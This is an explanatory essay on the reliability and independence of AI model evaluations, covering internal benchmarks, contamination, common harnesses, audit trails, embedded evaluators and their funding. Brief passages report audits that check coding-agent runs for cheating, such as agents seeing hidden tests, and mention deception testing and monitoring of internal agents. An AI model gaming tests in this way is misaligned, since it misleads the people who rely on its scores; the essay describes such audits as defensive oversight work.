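Astra came first on all four internal tests, but readers can't tell whether it did worse on others that OpenAI didn't report. They also can't inspect the tasks, look for correct answers that the grader rejected, or repeat the test with a different harness. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found serious faults that outsiders could confirm because the tasks were public. A similar fault in an internal test could go unnoticed for years.

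Even the name of an internal test can mislead. Astra's 4.2% on the "internal hallucination benchmark" seems to be the rate at which it made misleading claims about its own abilities. TNW reports a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. The two figures measure different things, but someone worried about invented facts could easily be reassured by the 4.2%.

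Reuel and Hardy found "barely any details about the evaluation" when they looked for the internal test in Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. They couldn't find even the number of test items, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the margin of error. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about 1.8 points either way, and a later result of 2% could be partly luck. With 5,000 items, the margin would be 0.6 points and the change would need another explanation.

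Other companies also report scores on internal benchmarks. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it reported that the model solved 64% of problems in an internal coding evaluation, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI later introduced "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which a new model scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. Cursor, which makes a code editor, compared its first Composer model with others on its internal CursorBench. It grouped the rivals into classes such as "Best Open" and showed only the best score in each, so readers could not see how most individual models scored.

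### Why do developers keep tests private?

The best reason for developers to build their own tests is to avoid contamination of the kind found in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI built its test of recent V8 flaws because it was concerned that models might have learned about the older flaws in ExploitBench during training. Astra scored 100% on the older test and 39.0% on the new one, so in this case the internal test made the model look worse. The drop doesn't measure contamination, because the new test covers different flaws, and OpenAI notes that some of them may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires.

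Internal tests can also be closer to real work. CursorBench uses requests that Cursor's engineers made while programming. It checks whether the answer works and follows the conventions of the existing code, as the maintainers in METR's study wanted. Company tests can also be harder than public ones. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves almost no room for improvement, but 40.9% on OpenAI's data science tasks.

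These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but not to withhold the number of tasks, the scoring method or the margin of error, because publishing those would not help anyone train on the answers.

Keeping a test secret also prevents only some kinds of overfitting. When an outside organisation holds a private test set, developers can't see the tasks. With an internal test, the developer can run the tasks as often as it likes while building the model, so it may end up choosing versions that suit that test. Rival companies can't do the same, so the developer's own model has an advantage even if nobody trained on the tasks. A company can reasonably use such a test to decide whether its new model is better than its last one, but the result is much weaker evidence that the model is better than a competitor's.

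### How much do developers disclose?

Surveys of AI companies suggest that OpenAI's long footnotes are not typical. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had revised the questions, so the fall may partly reflect a stricter standard. The index covers subjects such as training data and energy use as well as testing, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a company hides its test methods.

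The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in early 2026, looked at 30 agents, including chat assistants, browser tools and business products. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. These figures concern safety, and companies have more commercial reason to publish scores for ability. Both surveys rely on what companies have made public, so they can count missing information but cannot show whether a company never ran a test or ran it and didn't publish the result.

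## What would independent evaluation require?

When a developer leaves a result out of its launch table, someone else can still run the test. An evaluation is independent if the party that designs, runs and publishes it does not gain from the result. Independence doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, because an independent evaluator can still test the wrong version of a model or use broken tasks. Buyers can rely on an evaluation only if it meets seven conditions.

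### Seven conditions

The evaluator should have no financial stake in the result. An evaluator that hopes for more business from a company has a reason to choose whichever of two defensible methods favors that company, even if it never falsifies anything. An evaluator can also have financial ties to a rival of the company it assesses. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its outside assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know.

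The evaluator should test the model that people can use. Epoch AI ran the released version of o3 on FrontierMath and got a score 15 points below OpenAI's. Arena, however, ranked a version of Llama 4 that users couldn't download.

The tasks should be new to the developer. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's problems before it announced its score on the benchmark. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, tries to avoid this problem by testing models on unreleased data in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE).

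Before seeing any results, the evaluator should decide which tasks to leave out, how many runs to average, how to count refusals and which reasoning effort to report. Two options for each give 16 possible scores for the same model, and an evaluator who chooses afterwards may pick the one that fits its expectations. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* listed the five criteria the British fact-checking charity would use to judge chatbots, before it published its first report. This is a good start, although a criterion such as "transparency" still leaves room for choice in the marking.

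The evaluator should be free to publish bad results. NIST's *AITE Overview* says that the institute posts the results of every system and names the organisation that submitted it. Arena, by contrast, lets developers keep the scores of unreleased models private, and Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the internal evidence it examined in October.

Outsiders should have enough information to check the work. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain what a test is for and what kind of use it represents, such as use by a typical person, a specialist or someone with bad intentions. OpenAI's internal hallucination test doesn't give outsiders enough information, since readers can't even find out how many items it contains.

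The last condition is a common harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, runs a public dashboard of model scores. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that every model gets the same simple harness, Terminus-2, whose only tool is a command line. CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, to see whether it could reproduce the company's figures.

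| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 is 4.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by the developers' figures, but 6.2 points behind on the common harness. The benchmark has 731 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference between two scores, so only the 6.2-point gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

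The results also partly support OpenAI. When CAIS used Codex, its scores came within four points of all three of OpenAI's figures, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the harness. A common harness is not neutral either, because a bare command line lowers the scores of OpenAI's models far more than those of Anthropic's. It tests all the models under the same conditions, but a buyer who plans to use Codex would learn more from the Codex scores. A common harness also doesn't fix the broken tasks that OpenAI found in this benchmark.

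### How can anyone check a secret test?

Publishing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders find faults in them, but also lets developers train on them. OpenAI's engineers could read the SWE-bench tests, so they were able to show that one required a function called `get_annotation`. Models from three companies were able to memorise some of the fixes because the fixes were also public.

Keeping test questions secret has limits too. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often use substitute datasets to try to improve performance on known tests, even when none of the real questions has leaked. Most leading commercial models also run on their developers' computers, so the evaluator normally has to send every private question to the company whose model it is testing. After the first run, the questions stay secret only if the company doesn't keep them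 or doesn't train on them.

One remedy is to write new tasks at regular intervals. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench sorts its problems by release date, which makes leaks easier to detect. Naman Jain, one of its creators, described a DeepSeek model whose success rate fell from roughly 50% to between 15 and 20% on problems newer than the model, according to a summary of his talk by the conference series AI Engineer. Harder problems could also cause such a drop, so an evaluator would need to check whether models released later also do worse on the same problems. New tasks cost money to write, and scores from different rounds are not comparable unless the evaluator retests older models on the new tasks.

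Another remedy is to give the private tasks to a trusted holder, which is the idea behind AITE. Researchers submit an original dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. AITE launched in July 2026 with results from a single model on three tests:

- reading images used to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons (641 trials)
- examining images of genetic variants (10,000 trials)
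- recognising public emergencies in camera images (3,000 trials)

None of these tests covers coding, translation or summarisation, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of datasets. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports NIST's warning not to assume that the early results predict performance across all real-world uses. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay out, and the promise to publish every result covers only developers that take part.

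As a compromise, an evaluator could write 1,000 tasks, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private. Suppose a model later scores 80% on the public half and 72% on the private half. Random selection makes the halves about equally hard, and the 8-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 5 points, so the developer most likely trained on the public tasks or on others like them. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't allow this comparison, because its public and private tasks come from different projects.

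The holder can also let an outside auditor inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor doesn't need to read them all. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one broken task about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). If 30% were broken, as OpenAI believes of SWE-Bench Pro, the sample would contain about 18, enough to make the problem obvious. Scale Labs, part of the company that made Pro, says it commissioned an independent final audit of another set of coding prompts after its own reviewers had cut the set from 2,500 to 1,500. Such an audit is better than none, but the company that pays for it also chooses the auditor.

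| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at intervals | All the tasks, once a round is over | Later rounds may be easier or harder |
| Trusted holder | The method and the margin of error | Faulty tasks can go unnoticed |
| Partial release | The public tasks, and the gap between the two scores | The gap means little unless the split is random |
| Outside audit | The auditor's verdict | Readers have to trust the auditor |

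These remedies work best together. An evaluator can keep the tasks private while they are in use, let an auditor inspect a sample, and publish the whole set when it replaces them. To prove that it did not change the tasks in the meantime, it can run the file of tasks through a hash function before the first test and publish the result. A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter in the file would produce a different code, but nobody can work out the tasks from the code alone. Once the evaluator releases the tasks, anyone can run the same program and check that the codes match. The evaluator can use the same method to show that it did not change its analysis plan.

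### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposed this rule in November 2026 because companies act on scores without knowing how carefully anyone has checked the benchmark. He cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that the benchmark's own creators have given up on it. Under his rule, a score would come with:

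- an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- the details that the tests require but the instructions leave out
- the steps taken to limit leaks
- the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Such a trail would let a reader of an 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro also see the score on the sound tasks alone. Outsiders can't calculate the second score until OpenAI publishes its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to developers' internal benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders never see.

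Checking test runs for faults can take little staff time. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversation with simulated users, has an AI agent apply a 13-point checklist to find faulty runs, such as those in which the coding agent could see the hidden tests. After each batch of tests, the researchers spend about one working day reading the records and adding rules for new kinds of failure.

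*OWE-Bench* (2026) tests 14 models on 26 engineering tasks, and its researchers reviewed all 2,912 runs for cheating. They set eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and left the ranking unchanged. The audit was still useful because it lets readers rule out widespread obvious cheating as the reason for the leader's position. The researchers acknowledge that finding no attempts would not prove that there were none.

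In other cases the errors are large. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined evaluation systems including HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents. Correct grading cut one score from 0.99 to 0.17, and a 13-point gap between two harnesses disappeared once every attempt had a grade. Another error doubled the costs shown for some entries but not others. The researchers could find these errors because the code and run records were public, but publication "does not perform the audit". HAL's maintainers quickly corrected the code, but the published numbers didn't change because they aren't recalculated automatically. An audit trail therefore also needs dated corrections to the scores.

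Ganhotra's second score can be unfair if auditors examine only the tasks that one model failed. Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 tasks. The auditors check only A's failures and remove six broken tasks, three of which B had passed. A's score rises to 80 out of 94, or 85%, and B's to 77 out of 94, or 82%. A now leads partly because nobody checked the tasks that only B failed. Auditors can avoid this by examining a random sample, or every task that any of the models failed.

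### Why access is not yet evidence

Some questions about a model can only be answered from inside the company that made it, such as how many times the company ran a test before publishing a score. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, an arrangement known as embedding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the companies' commitment as "employee-like access" to how they train, evaluate and deploy models.

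Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from these commitments and asks how to make the results useful. OpenAI's internal hallucination test illustrates the difference between access and evidence. The GPT-6 Astra launch page gave two different rates for the test, and an evaluator with a staff pass could spend a month at OpenAI without learning which was right. To find out, they would need the test items, the grader's decisions, a record of every run and enough time to study them. They would also need permission to report that the company had published a wrong number.

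Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, similarly warns that embedding safety evaluators in companies may achieve little if the evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims the developer has made. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that evaluators should work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

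The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what companies would have to accept. Companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would have full editorial control. A company could remove material before publication only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets. It should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions.

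On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but says the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil different commitments, made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

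Most of this effort concerns danger rather than everyday quality. GovAI's three priorities are how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, how they restrict those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. A buyer who wants to know whether a model translates contracts well would learn little from work on any of them. But evaluators could use the same access to settle questions about advertised scores, if companies let them see unpublished results and search the training data for benchmark tasks.

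### Who judges the evaluators?

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, which evaluates models itself, founded and chairs the forum. METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio were also early adopters.

Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard has serious gaps. Its checklist question about employment covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company under test, or a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, and AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose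 relevant conflicts. But evaluators who answer only the checklist's questions could leave such talks out.

Other fields have stricter rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous four years. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a company, or to its competitor, join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. The associations' approach would suit AI evaluation, where many people who understand the models have worked for the companies that make them. In a comment on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a reader counters that expertise is scarce, so critics should point to specific bad decisions instead of inferring harm from people's connections. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these connections changed a result. Still, a readily available list of recent jobs would take little effort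 to compile and would help readers look for such effects.

Public standards are at an early stage. NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own AI tests, with comments open until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, among other things. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on how qualified and independent the outside evaluators of such models should be. The Act's requirements for these models concern large-scale harm, so meeting them does not show that a model performs everyday tasks, such as summarising, well.

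### Who tests models now, and who pays?

Full Fact's project is one of the closest so far to an independent test of everyday quality. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked the responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

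Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated information as if it were current. Others presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, an error that someone who didn't know the rules would be unlikely to notice.

Repeating the questions daily is a good way to test reliability, but it doesn't make up for having so few of them. A chatbot that gets 18 of the 22 right scores 82%, but as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions, that score has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Asking the same questions on another 70 days would show how stable the answers are, but wouldn't narrow that margin much. Full Fact also publishes its questions and model answers, so a developer could correct those 22 answers and little else. The charity will need new questions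 to measure improvement in later reports.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has technical staff and government funding, but different aims. UK AISI lists its priorities as misuse, effects on society and systems that act on their own. Private organisations do much of the routine comparison of models, and they depend on different sources of money:

| Evaluator | Main work | Source of money | Main limit for buyers |
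|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Runs and publishes benchmarks | Non-profit funding; OpenAI paid for FrontierMath | A developer helped fund a test of its own model |
| Artificial Analysis | Combines many tests into indexes | Sales to businesses | Needs to keep customers, and its weights affect the ranking |
| CAIS | Dashboard with a common harness | Non-profit funding | The harness suits some developers' models better than others |
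| Full Fact | Daily questions to chatbots | A charity, partly through donations | Few questions, with a British focus |
| NIST | Private tests through AITE | US taxpayers | Three specialised tests so far |
| UK AISI | Tests for serious risks | UK taxpayers | Little on everyday quality |

Every source of funding leaves an evaluator under some pressure. A company has to please its customers, a charity has to please its donors, and a government may lose interest or change its priorities. Buyers are safest relying on results that evaluators with different funders agree on.

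### How can human judgement be part of the test?

For specialised work, independent evaluators can have experts, rather than volunteers who visit a website, compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Detecting a model that wins 60% of the time takes about 194 decisive comparisons. If three experts each judge all of them at 12 an hour, they need about 49 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate METR originally paid its programmers, that comes to about $7,300. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $19,000 in computing. Expert judgement can therefore cost less than running a benchmark, although reviewing whole programs takes much longer than comparing short answers. Evaluators should also include some human work, as METR did with its human patches, to find out how strict the experts are.

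Paid annotators suit large jobs with clear instructions, such as marking translation errors. When professional translators saw three translations at once, they needed about 54 seconds per paragraph. At that speed, marking 300 paragraphs from each of 18 systems would take about 81 hours.

To learn what ordinary users prefer, an evaluator needs a panel that resembles them. The evaluator would first decide whose preferences matter, for example those of office workers who write in a second language, and then recruit people in the right proportions by age, occupation and experience with AI. It would pay participants so that the panel didn't consist only of enthusiasts.

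Each person can judge several pairs of answers, but ten votes from one person carry less information than ten votes from different people, because the same taste affects them all. Survey researchers allow for this with the formula

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of votes, m is the number per person and r is the correlation between votes by the same person. With 150 people, ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,500 votes are worth 1,500 / 1.9, or about 789. That is just enough to detect a model that wins 55% of decisive comparisons, provided there are no ties. At 12 votes an hour and an assumed wage of $20, the panel would cost about $2,500, plus recruitment.

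The evaluator should publish results for each group as well as the average, because the average can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. It should also check some answers against sources or test results, because even a representative panel can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

### Objections and practical obstacles

Independent evaluation also needs funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but companies could still influence the fund as a group, for example by favouring evaluators who avoid awkward questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation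 Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims currently depend on companies' own tests or on contractors the companies have chosen, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

Evaluators can also save money by testing less. According to UK AISI, the French government's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision the results are meant to inform. A hospital choosing between two models for writing up consultations would learn more from testing them on 200 real consultations than from another general index.

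Delay is a stronger objection to compulsory reviews before release than to tests of quality. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, Carvao reports the view that government reviews should take no more than a few weeks, because a slow bureaucracy would harm the US in competition with other countries. Carvao proposes setting deadlines by law and limiting reviews to the most powerful systems. An evaluator comparing translation quality can start on the day the model comes out, so it doesn't need to delay the release. Some buyers will have chosen by then, but they can often switch.

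Companies also object that outsiders could expose trade secrets, weaken protections against misuse or see customers' private data. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, records these concerns and notes that evaluators can use a programming interface to send requests without seeing the model's code. That is enough for most questions about quality, since a buyer wants to know how good the answers are rather than how the model produces them. Checking for contamination is harder because it may require the training data. Instead of releasing that data, a company could let an auditor search it for benchmark tasks and publish only the number of matches.

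An uninvited evaluator still needs an account from the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* points out that companies can restrict users' accounts and block certain requests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* considers access inadequate even for established evaluators such as METR, Apollo and the US government's AI testing centre. Early or privileged access can also make an evaluator more cautious, because the developer may not invite it back after a harsh report. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 does not address this pressure, and a promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce when a company can invite someone else.

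Evaluators who study everyday quality can avoid some of this pressure by paying for the same access as any other customer, which also ensures that they test the product people buy. But a company can still close a paying customer's account. Some respondents to NTIA proposed a legal "safe harbor" that would protect research into AI risks from intellectual property claims and other lawsuits. This protection would not stop a company from closing an account, and a test of translation or summarisation might not qualify as research into risk.
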